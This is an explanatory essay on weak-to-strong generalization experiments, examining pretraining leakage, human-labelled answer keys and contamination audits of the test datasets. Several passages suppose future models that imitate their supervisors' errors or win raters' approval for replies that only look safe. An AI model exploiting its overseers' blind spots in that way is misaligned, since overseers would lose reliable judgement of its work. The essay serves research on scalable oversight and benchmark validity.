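# Pretraining Leakage in Weak-to-Strong Experiments: When the Student Has Already Seen the Answers

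## The weak-to-strong experiment and the leakage objection

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large AI model, trained on the partly wrong answers of a smaller one, becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted a stand-in for the problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which is hard to study directly. Developers shape chat models largely through human judgements of the models' replies, which works as long as the judges can tell a good reply from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, to use the paper's example, human reviewers will not reliably know whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run.

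In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. If the large model overcomes the small one's mistakes, that is some evidence that a superhuman system could overcome human mistakes. But the large model has already read an enormous amount of human writing about the tasks in the experiment, and some of that writing may contain the right answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and raised it as a reason to doubt their own results.

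### Pretraining, finetuning and test sets

A language model starts out as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, its developers adjust those settings to make the network better at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection, much of it from the web. Nobody marks answers right or wrong, because the text supplies the target. The network still has to learn some chemistry to predict the next line of a worked chemistry exercise.

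Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a narrow dataset, usually made of inputs paired with labels, which are the answers the developers want. It can teach a model something new, but often it only gets the model to apply what it already knows to a task, which researchers call elicitation.

Researchers hold back part of the dataset as a test set and count how many of its items the finetuned model gets right. This score is a valid measure of the model's ability only if the model has not seen the items before. Researchers can easily keep test items out of the finetuning data, but keeping them out of the pretraining data is harder because that data covers a large part of the public internet, and a copy could be anywhere in it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines dataset contamination as the intentional or unintentional use of evaluation data in training,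 and classifies it as a form of data leakage.

### Three steps and one ratio

For each task, Burns and colleagues went through the same three steps.

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. They then ran it on examples it had not trained on and kept its predictions, the "weak labels", a fair share of which are wrong. On the language tasks they split each dataset in half for this, one half to train the supervisor and the other for it to label.
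2. They finetuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels, without showing it any correct ones. This is the strong student.
3. They finetuned the same large pretrained model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which the paper treats as a measure of everything the large model knows about the task.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and were base models, meaning they had only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest, but they all used the same pretraining dataset. Any answers in that dataset were therefore available to the small supervisor too, although a larger model can retain more of its training data.

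The paper condenses the three accuracies into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 8/20, or 0.4. A student at 90% would score 1. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0, as the research group EleutherAI notes in its account of the setup. A student that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

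One would expect the number to be close to zero, because training pushes the student towards the weak labels, errors included, and with unlimited data the student ought to imitate them perfectly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher at 70%, and finishes at 75%. The extra five points cannot have come from the teacher's labels alone. Burns and colleagues attribute such gains to what the student learned in pretraining. A strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, they argue, so the weak supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's many capabilities the task calls for.

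### Tasks and results

The experiment used three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment, reading comprehension and simple science, all converted to yes-or-no problems. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several question-and-answer pairs, each marked correct or incorrect, with the two classes balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The chess task used puzzles from lichess.org, in which the model is given the moves that led to a position and must produce the best next one. In the third task, reward modelling for ChatGPT, the model is given two replies to the same user and predicts which one a human rater preferred. Developers use such a predictor as the training signal for a chat model, so this task is the closest of the three to the supervision problem that motivated the work. Its data belonged to OpenAI and were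 not public.

On the language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor. It recovered nearly 80% when an added training term reinforced its own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but results were mixed on chess and poor on reward modelling, where students recovered about a tenth of the gap.

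Later researchers kept both the datasets and the ratio. *Great Models Think Alike* reuses 15 of the language tasks with smaller models, so any leak in those datasets carries over. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Because agents can raise the PGR this much, it matters a lot whether it measures the right thing.

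### The objection in the authors' own terms

The evidence that the student's advantage comes from pretraining has since grown stronger. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Students built from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, in what the paper describes as a phase transition. A general grasp of language and the world would explain this result, but having read the answers would explain it equally well, since both accumulate as pretraining goes on.

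The same paper also shows mathematically that a student can, in principle, owe its success to pretraining without having seen any answers. In this analysis, the pretraining data have no labels. They vary more along one direction than along the others, and pretraining helps to the degree that this direction aligns with the one that determines the correct answers. The result doesn't establish whether the GPT-4 student had seen answers, which depends on what its training text contained.

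Burns and colleagues write that the pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans". Their large models had been trained on text in which people perform the tasks at human level, so they worry that eliciting that performance may be artificially easy. Human-written text will not show superhuman performance in the same way. A superhuman model's knowledge might be more "latent", by which they mean learned without ever appearing as a worked example in the data, and so harder to elicit.

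In their discussion, they give the example of SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, which consists of simple science questions. They think it highly likely that similar questions occur in the GPT-4 pretraining data, at least implicitly, and more generally that models may have seen many of the tasks indirectly, through questions on online forums or slight reframings. A superhuman system may instead learn the abilities we would most want from it through reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, or from raw data, without seeing a person demonstrate them in training. They conclude that this difference "could cause our results to be overly optimistic".

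The argument has three parts, some more secure than others. It is hard to dispute that the models had seen something like SciQ. The claim that future systems will acquire their most important abilities without human examples is a plausible forecast about how companies will build them. The claim that such abilities are harder to elicit is an intuition, and Burns and colleagues label it as one, but the argument depends mostly on it. The ceiling model has read the same text as the student, so leaked answers would help both. Leakage makes the PGR too high only if it helps the student trained on bad labels more than the ceiling model trained on good ones, and "easier to elicit" is a claim of that kind. The paper leaves the question to later work, apart from one small experiment on images, whose student had never seen a classification label in pretraining, and a conjecture that leakage inflates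 the results of prompting more than those of finetuning.

Burns and colleagues also give a separate reason why optimism could be misplaced, one easily confused with leakage. A future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, and might respond to human supervision by imitating the supervisors, errors included. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the weak label into every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR of plain finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. This problem depends on how easily the student can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, whereas leakage depends on how easily it can find the right answer, so an experiment free of one may still have the other.

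### Four grades of leakage

"Supervision from humans" in the pretraining data can mean anything from a copied answer key to text that shows what a word ordinarily means. Several of the 22 datasets ask for moral verdicts, so suppose a test item reads "I stopped paying my gardener because he grew a beard" and its correct label is "unjust". The pretraining data might contain any of the following.

- (a) The test item with its answer. Someone has uploaded the dataset to a public code repository, and the file contains the sentence about the gardener next to the word "unjust".
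- (b) The same question reworded. A forum post complains that an employer is withholding wages from the man who mows his lawn, all because of a new beard, and the replies agree that this is unfair.
- (c) The task and its format, without these items. A teaching website lists a hundred other short statements of the form "I stopped doing this because of that", each marked just or unjust. The gardener is not among them.
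- (d) Only the human concept behind the labels. Novels, court reports and letters to newspapers show, over millions of pages, what people call unjust. None of them presents a statement with a verdict attached.

The copied item (a) and the reworded item (b) are test-set contamination. Any model trained on human text is familiar with the task (c) and has the bare concept (d). Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) make the same distinction in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They count as contamination any leaked information that signals the correct label for at least one test example, including paraphrases as well as exact copies. They exclude what they call prior task understanding, such as having trained on other datasets of the same kind. They also exclude general language understanding, such as having some grasp of what "positive" and "negative" mean before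 being asked to classify sentiment. That grasp probably helps the model, but it doesn't reveal the label of any test example.

Rewording is a matter of degree. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) sorts semantic duplicates of programming problems, meaning training texts that express a test item in other words, into seven forms. These range from a nearly word-for-word restatement, through translation into another human or programming language, to a differently stated problem that the same algorithm solves. At that far end, it is debatable whether a model has seen the test item or just learned some programming. A maths problem with the same wording but different numbers, a kind of near-duplicate that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, is similarly hard to classify, because the original answer is now wrong but the same method still works.

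A test question can also appear in the pretraining data without its answer. If the sentence about the gardener appears with no verdict, the model has seen the input but not the label. Palavalli and colleagues generally don't count this as contamination, though they grant that it probably raises scores somewhat by making the model familiar with the material. Someone reading a PGR should worry instead about input-and-label contamination, where the question and correct answer appear together.

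The SciQ example in Burns and colleagues falls somewhere between a reworded item and a familiar task. They suspect that the pretraining data contains "similar" science questions, which might be the same questions in other words or different questions from the same school syllabus. The difference matters because searches of the training text can find copies and some paraphrases, and researchers can then drop the affected items or write new ones. Wen and colleagues report having made sure that memorised pretraining data alone would not solve their datasets, which deals with copied and reworded items. This safeguard does not remove what a model has learned from millions of conversations about which replies people like, and no filter could remove that knowledge without removing most human writing. Even a science question written this morning, which no model can have read, would come in a format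 that the student knows well and ask about facts that people have explained online many times.

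## Human labels as the ground truth of the test datasets

In weak-to-strong experiments, human answers appear in the pretraining text, which worries Burns and colleagues, and also make up most of the answer keys. All three accuracies in the PGR are measured against such a key. Crowd workers, Reddit voters, film-review readers and textbook authors supplied the keys for the language datasets, so the "correct" answer there is usually the one these people gave. How much this matters varies by dataset.

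### Six answer keys

ETHICS, which supplies several of the 22 language datasets, has more than 130,000 examples that call for a moral judgement. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write the scenarios, and then paid other workers to relabel them. For justice, duties and commonsense morality they kept an example only if at least four of five relabellers agreed. For character traits all three had to agree, and for rankings of how pleasant two situations are, a majority of seven. They took the longer commonsense scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes, 95% of them for the same verdict. (The page that supplied the label is thus itself public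 text.)

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and drew their workers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When English-speaking workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test scenarios, their majority vote matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches come from unfamiliar idioms and misunderstandings, and only some from cultural differences.

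Social IQa has about 38,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations, such as what Alex will want to do next after spilling food all over the floor. For *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), workers wrote the situations, the questions, and both right and wrong answers. Three other workers then picked the answer they thought right, and five more did so for the development and test items. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and threw out items without a majority. Three new workers later scored 87% on a sample of 900 development items and 84% on 900 test items, so they disagreed with the label on roughly one test item in six.

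The task in SST-2 is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It is a two-way version of a dataset by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, who took their sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes website. An earlier dataset had labelled each sentence by the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, but Socher's team instead had three readers rate each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. The verdict and the readers' impressions can differ. One reviewer compared a film to "swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine", but the site listed the review as favourable because it gave three stars out of five. According to the supplement, Socher and colleagues told workers that the task was "highly subjective" and that, in general, the researchers had no right answer in mind. To measure human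 accuracy, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tested crowd workers on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks that includes SST-2. After brief instructions and 20 examples per task, the workers averaged 87.1 across the suite.

The other three datasets did not get their answers from a vote. For SciQ, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, showed a worker three paragraphs from science textbooks. The worker chose one and wrote a question with an answer clear from the paragraph. A second worker added three wrong options, helped by a model's suggestions. Each label therefore comes from one person, who could see the source paragraph while writing it. In a separate check, people could not tell these questions from real exam questions, but that check tested the questions' style, not whether the answers are true.

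BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, such as whether there are blue whales in the Atlantic. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had one annotator per question find a Wikipedia passage that answered it and mark yes or no. Three of the researchers also labelled 110 questions themselves, settling disagreements by discussion, and the original annotations matched theirs 90% of the time. The researchers judged this good enough to keep a single label for the rest.

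In *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the model chooses the most likely continuation of a video caption or a how-to article. The right answer is the text that actually came next, so no human vote was needed. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled a classifier. Human workers then removed machine-written endings that sounded realistic. On the video captions, human accuracy rose from 60% before this step to 94% after it, partly because the researchers also kept the items on which workers agreed most. A majority vote of five workers scored 95.6% on the whole test set.

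ETHICS, Social IQa and HellaSwag all discard items on which people disagree. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it removes the items where someone with better judgement than the annotators would have the most to add.

### Chess moves and chat preferences

The chess puzzles are different because their answers don't depend on human opinion. Chess engines, which play far better than any person, can work out the best move in a position, so a student better than every human player would still get full marks.

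Preference data for chat models are at the other extreme. OpenAI's dataset is private, but *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training the same kind of reward model, shows how such labels are made. Annotators rate a chatbot's replies from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* measures their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. *HelpSteer2* then collected up to five ratings per reply, kept the three closest to one another, and removed annotators who were consistently out of line with the rest, which raised kappa to 0.706. Some of that gain must come from dropping careless raters and some from dropping people who honestly disagreed, but the final kappa doesn't show how much came from each.

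When people disagree, there is a limit on how well any model can predict their answers. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) gives an example from outside the 22 datasets. Sixteen people each answered the same 59 questions about which of two chains of associated concepts was more natural. A model that always predicted the majority's preference would match 70.1% of the individual answers, and no model could do better. A low ceiling on a preference task can therefore mean that the raters are divided, and by itself is weak evidence about how much the model knows.

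### How often the key is wrong

BoolQ offers the most direct evidence on label errors. Of the 11 mismatches that Clark and colleagues found in their 110 questions, six were debatable and five were clear mistakes where the annotator had misread the passage, an error rate of about 4.5%. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), a later study by other researchers, re-annotated 247 BoolQ items, and the majority of the new annotators reversed the original answer on 16 of them, or 6.5%. Both samples are small, and some of the 16 may also be debatable, but a fair guess is that one label in twenty is wrong.

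The evidence for Social IQa is less direct. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) had people separately rate the plausibility of every answer option for 125 items. The official answers averaged 3.86 and the highest-rated options 3.98, so on some items people found another option more plausible. The gap is small, though, so the official answer was usually the highest-rated option or close to it.

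It is tempting to conclude that errors like these spoil the PGR. Often they don't. Suppose a fraction $e$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which questions a model finds hard. A model with true accuracy $a$ then matches the key in two ways, by being right where the label is right and by being wrong where the label is wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

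Random label errors shift and shrink the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model by the same rule, so the effect cancels out of the PGR. If 6.5% of labels were wrong, a perfect model would score only 93.5%, but the PGR would not change. Annotators who occasionally misread a passage therefore probably do little to distort the PGR.

The problem with human labels is mistakes that the models share with the annotators. One of the first questions in SciQ asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and the official answer, like the textbook paragraph, is alpha decay. That is true for a source outside the body, because skin stops alpha particles, but alpha decay is generally the most harmful kind once somebody has inhaled or swallowed the source. A model trained heavily on school textbooks will match the label easily, while one that reasons like a radiation physicist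 has some reason to choose another answer.

If 50 labels in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions follow popular misconceptions like this, a model A that answers every question truthfully scores 950. A model B that answers 930 of the 950 soundly labelled questions correctly and repeats 45 of the 50 misconceptions scores 975, although only 935 of its answers are true. If the weak supervisor scores 700 and the ceiling model, trained on the same answer key, scores 975, then B as a student would have a PGR of 1 and A would have only 0.91, even though A answered 65 more questions truthfully.

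There is little evidence on how often real models behave like B. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, but the supervisors were small language models, and human writing has no particular reason to contain their errors. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares human and model judgements on scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark. It treats disagreement among people as meaningful rather than defining a single correct view, so it is not designed to count annotators' mistakes. A simple direct test would be to take items whose labels a re-annotation has reversed, like the 16 in BoolQ, and check whether a ceiling model agrees with the old label or the new one.

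### What a high PGR recovers

When people wrote the labels, the ceiling measures how well the strong model can predict those people's answers after training on a few thousand of them. This is narrower than what the ceiling is supposed to measure, which is everything the strong model knows about the task. Pretraining gives the model long practice at the same skill, since predicting the next words of a review, a forum verdict or a textbook means predicting what a person wrote. HellaSwag is almost the same task as pretraining, because the model has to pick the text that came next.

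Suppose a student trained on a poor supervisor's labels closes most of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. The weak labels have then led it to a human consensus that it could already predict. The student may also know the facts, but the consensus is true on most items, so the score cannot distinguish a student that reports what is true from one that reports what people would say. Their answers differ only where people are wrong, and there the test counts the false consensus answer as correct. These are the items that matter for finding out whether weak supervision would bring out knowledge that people lack.

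A model that scores above the human baseline is still being graded against human labels. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable, and describes one based on five workers' votes on 100 test items. For the baselines in *SuperGLUE* (2019), a suite of language tasks that includes BoolQ, workers checked each of their answers against the official label during training. The human score therefore measures how well people can reproduce earlier people's answers after a little coaching. A model that reached 95% on Social IQa, where individuals get 84%, would be better than individuals at predicting the majority's answer, but this would not be evidence that it understands the social situations in the questions better than the majority does.

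### Where people are the right standard

For some of these tasks, though, the goal is to match people's judgments. ETHICS counts a justification as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it in ordinary circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on these items by asking whether "most people" would believe the statement reasonable. On that definition, a student that disagrees with the consensus is wrong. And since we supervise AI systems largely to make them respect what people want, a student that recovers people's values from a bad supervisor's labels has done what its trainers hoped for.

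This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it covers only some of the tasks.

| Task | What settles the right answer | Is matching people success? |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Agreement among workers on clear cases | Yes, for the public the workers came from |
| SST-2 | The impression a sentence makes on readers | Yes |
| Social IQa | How people tend to act and feel | Mostly, though a majority can misjudge a situation |
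| HellaSwag | The text that really came next | Only as a guide to what is plausible |
| BoolQ | What the Wikipedia passage implies | No |
| SciQ | The science | No |
| Chess | The best move in the position | No |
| Chat preferences | The raters' opinions | Yes for taste, no for accuracy |

Even for ETHICS, the "yes" has limits. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* warns that majority labels can hide minority views, and ETHICS hides them more thoroughly by discarding contested cases. As a side test, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which voters were split, to see whether models could tell contested cases from clear ones. The models of 2020 scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Those models are out of date, but a student's PGR on the main dataset would not reveal the same weakness in a current model, because a model can learn the consensus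 without learning which cases are contested.

Human labels are hardest to treat as ground truth for chat preferences. People are the authority on whether they like a friendly tone, or whether they want a program to ask before it deletes their files, but whether the program will ask is a question of fact. A rater who cannot read the code will prefer the reply that looks safe, even when it isn't, and a student that predicts this rater perfectly will make the same mistake.

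## Searches of pretraining data for the test datasets

People wrote most of the answers in the test datasets, but a model can only have memorised answers that were in its training text. Researchers check for this with a contamination audit, searching the corpus (the pretraining text) for each test item and marking the item as contaminated or clean. Together, the main published audits cover 13 of the 22 language datasets in the weak-to-strong experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can audit the corpus of the GPT-4 models that Burns and colleagues used.

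### How to find a test item in a corpus

The simplest method is exact matching, in which an auditor searches the corpus for the text of a test item, such as "I stopped paying my gardener because he grew a beard", usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. A match is strong evidence of a copy if the sentence is long or odd, but weaker if it is short and ordinary, because two people may have written it independently. The bigger problem is that exact matching misses copies with even one misspelt word or a formatting tag in the middle of the sentence.

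Matching word sequences is less strict. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, or of n tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The gardener sentence has ten words and therefore three 8-grams. Suppose the corpus lacks the item but contains a blog post with the sentence "I stopped paying my gardener because he grew lazy". The post shares the first 8-gram, and whether the item counts as contaminated depends on the auditor's rule. For GPT-3, OpenAI called an item "dirty" if it shared any n-gram with the corpus, with n between 8 and 13 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated only if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the corpus, and here only one in three does. If the auditor counts words instead, eight of the ten lie inside the match, so the item scores 80% and exceeds the threshold. Google's 8-gram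 rule gives the right result here, since the blog post isn't a copy and even suggests a different verdict.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four of these rules and found that small changes to the rule greatly affect the result. In PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, 33.8% of the items shared at least one 10-token sequence with the corpus of Meta's Llama 1 models, and 67.9% shared an 8-token sequence. The rule that worked best overall counted only the longest single match in each item. Adding up all the matches makes an item look copied when it only contains several stock phrases from unrelated pages.

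Neither method can find a paraphrase. For that, auditors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare the embeddings of test items with those of chunks of the corpus, and a person or another model judges whether the texts in the closest pairs mean the same thing. An embedding search could find the forum post about an employer who withholds wages from a bearded gardener. It takes a lot of computation, so auditors usually cover only part of a corpus. Closeness in meaning is also a poor test of contamination for factual questions, because any text that teaches the fact will be close to the question. Singh and colleagues tried an embedding search in a pilot and set it aside, partly because it missed too many matches.

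### The estimated performance gain

Finding a test item in the corpus doesn't show that it helped the model. To measure that, auditors compare the model's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the clean items alone. Singh and colleagues call the difference the estimated performance gain. If an auditor has flagged a fraction $f$ of the items, then

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = f\,(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

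where each $A$ is the accuracy on that group of items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 400 are flagged, and the model gets 90% of the flagged items and 75% of the clean ones right. Its overall accuracy is 81% and the estimated gain is 6 points. With only 40 flagged items and the same two accuracies, the gain would be 0.6 points.

This number is a correlation, and it may overstate the effect of contamination because flagged items may be easier. A question that people discuss all over the web is probably about something well known, and a model would do better on it even if its developers had removed every copy. Detection errors can instead make the gain look too small. If the auditor's method misses paraphrases, contaminated items stay in the "clean" group and raise its score. False alarms also shrink the gain by moving ordinary items into the flagged group.

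The clean group can also be too small for a useful comparison. ANLI R2, one of the 22 datasets, asks whether a statement follows from a short passage. In Google's audit for its FLAN model, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, 97.9% of the items were flagged and the gain was 4.8 points. ANLI R2 has 1,000 test items, so only about 21 were clean. If a model gets half its answers right, its accuracy on 21 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 4.8-point gain could easily be chance. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the paper that introduced FLAN, warns that the clean items may not resemble the full set and that its matching rule probably produces false alarms.

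Singh and colleagues try to reduce the noise by choosing, for each model and dataset, the rule and threshold that give the most statistically significant gain. This is sensible for finding contamination that matters, but it assumes that contamination has an effect, and it favours large estimates. They acknowledge that their method can't show that contamination is present but harmless, and that a careless search over rules could select one that merely flags easy questions.

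### Questions without answers, and questions with them

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, searched C4 for exact matches to test examples. C4 is a corpus that Google had used to train its T5 models, and it contains 365 million documents filtered from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers separated cases where both the input and its label appear from cases where only the input appears.

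Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for answers only in tasks where the answer is a piece of text. In XSum, for example, the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article, and 15.5% of the correct summaries were in C4. For yes-or-no and classification tasks, they searched for the inputs alone. Three of these tasks are in the weak-to-strong suite. C4 contained 14.4% of the test inputs from CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, 11.0% of those from SST-2, and 2.4% of those from BoolQ. Dodge and colleagues found no case where C4 had picked up an uploaded dataset's questions together with their labels.

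An input-only match can still leak information about the label. If C4 contains a sentence from SST-2, the most likely reason is that it contains the film review the sentence came from. The rest of the review, and perhaps a star rating, would then be on the same page, so a reader could probably infer the label even though the page doesn't state it.

An input-only match sometimes reveals much less. Dodge and colleagues also searched for QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions, so a model trained on C4 had seen much of the source text, as it would have seen other Wikipedia text, but few of the test questions.

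Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used a stricter test on more data. They searched C4, OSCAR, RedPajama (an open imitation of the Llama 1 corpus) and the Pile, on which EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, for items from 82 datasets. Each dataset had at least two input fields, such as a passage and a question, and an item counted as contaminated only if a single document contained all its input fields word for word. They left out single-sentence tasks like SST-2 because the sentence might occur naturally, and ignored labels because a file might store the same label as a word or as a number.

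For 67 of the 82 datasets, the contamination rate was below 5% in all four corpora. These include six from the weak-to-strong suite: BoolQ, CosmosQA, MC-TACO, MultiRC, PAWS and PIQA. Their rates were all under 0.5%, except for BoolQ in OSCAR, which was 3.05%.

WiC has the clearest overlap of all the datasets in the suite. Each item gives a word and two sentences that use it, and the model has to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. Elazar and colleagues found both sentences in a single C4 document for 64.4% of the test items. The figure was 60.2% for RedPajama, 49.4% for OSCAR and 18.6% for the Pile. The overlap probably arises because WiC's sentences come from dictionary resources such as WordNet and Wiktionary, which print example sentences under each meaning of a word. A dictionary page would therefore often contain both sentences and show whether they belong to the same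 meaning. The overlap plausibly includes the answers, although Elazar and colleagues did not check.

Rates can differ greatly between corpora. COPA, a small test of cause and effect outside the weak-to-strong suite, had a rate of 0.6% in C4 and 100% in RedPajama. RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, had a rate of 0.2% in C4 and 67.5% in RedPajama. Applying one corpus's percentage to another is therefore risky.

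Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, used a method that needs no access to a training corpus. They searched Bing for each question written out with its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. Close matches counted even if a few words were changed or inserted. They covered six multiple-choice datasets, of which only HellaSwag is in the weak-to-strong suite. Of its 10,042 development items, 12.4% appeared in Common Crawl between October 2020 and October 2023, and 12.0% of all the items appeared with the correct ending.

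The high share with answers makes sense because the right endings are original text, so a how-to article on the web includes the answer. Li and colleagues also found that the matches came from a small number of websites and had become much more common over time. The rate was 1.1% for Winogrande, whose writers composed their sentences from scratch.

The models that Li and colleagues tested scored up to 7 points higher on the contaminated HellaSwag items than on the clean ones. Only about an eighth of the items were contaminated, so this difference adds less than one point to the overall score.

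### Overlapping word sequences

Audits based on n-grams give much higher rates. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove test items from the data by cutting any 13-word overlap and the 200 characters on either side. According to Dodge and colleagues, a bug left some of the overlap in place, so OpenAI measured how much remained. Test and validation sets had similar rates of overlap, even though some test sets had no published labels, so much of the overlap must have been with passages and questions rather than labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* concludes that GPT-3 was "relatively insensitive to contamination".

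Google applied the same method to GLaM, a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. *GLaM* (2021) reports overlap for 968 of the 1,000 validation items in ANLI R2. ANLI R2 draws its passages largely from Wikipedia, so the overlap is evidence of little more than Wikipedia being in GLaM's corpus.

Singh and colleagues think that the early audits underestimated the effect of contamination because they sorted items badly. They ran their own search on the Llama 1 corpus and the Pile for 13 datasets, and measured the gain from contamination for seven models. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was at least 10 points on both HellaSwag and PIQA. For the Pythia models, gains ranged from about 2 to 8 points across the datasets. On Social IQa, their loosest settings flagged up to about half of the items, but no model gained significantly.

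Singh and colleagues' results for HellaSwag and PIQA may be due to common phrases in the corpus rather than copied questions. They scored both datasets by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. If part of the correct answer is a common phrase that occurs in the corpus, the model will assign that answer a higher probability even if the question was not in its training data. They question whether these matches should count as contamination. The doubt is larger for the weak-to-strong experiment, because Burns and colleagues turned both datasets into yes-or-no problems, where having seen a common phrase would help much less.

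Meta largely followed the advice of Singh and colleagues when it audited the corpus of its Llama 3 models in 2024. It flagged an item when the share of its tokens in 8-token sequences that also occurred in the corpus reached a cut-off, which it chose for each dataset to give the largest significant gain. Five of the datasets in its results belong to the weak-to-strong suite. The gains below are ranges over models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

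| Dataset | Items flagged | Estimated gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 96% | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 to 14.8 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| PIQA | 55% | 7.9 to 8.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 2.6 to 3.3 |

The 96% figure for BoolQ is probably overlap with Wikipedia text, since almost any web corpus contains the passages. In stricter searches, Elazar and colleagues found a question and its Wikipedia passage together for at most about 3% of the items in any corpus. A model that has read only the passage still has to work out the answer to the question. The gain of about 4 points is also uncertain. If Meta used the public development set of 3,270 questions, only about 130 were clean, and a score on 130 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The agreement among the three models adds little evidence because they answered the same 130 questions.

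*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to build better training corpora, found the opposite on BoolQ. Its audit also marked BoolQ as highly contaminated, but its own 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher without the most heavily overlapping items. For most other datasets in the audit, accuracy on the clean items was close to accuracy on the full set. On this evidence, contamination probably did little to raise any model's score on BoolQ.

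Leakage is harder to rule out for HellaSwag. Li and colleagues found about one item in eight in full, which is worth less than a point, while Meta used a looser rule, flagged 85% of the items and estimated a gain of about 15 points. Part of the difference must come from the rule and from how Meta chose its cut-off. Part may also come from the dataset's mix of sources. HellaSwag combines how-to articles, which are on the web, with video captions that people wrote for a research dataset. If the flagged items are mostly articles and the clean ones mostly captions, the gain would partly reflect which of the two is easier for a language model. Even so, the correct endings of many items are public text, so some real leakage is likely. The true gain is probably between the two estimates.

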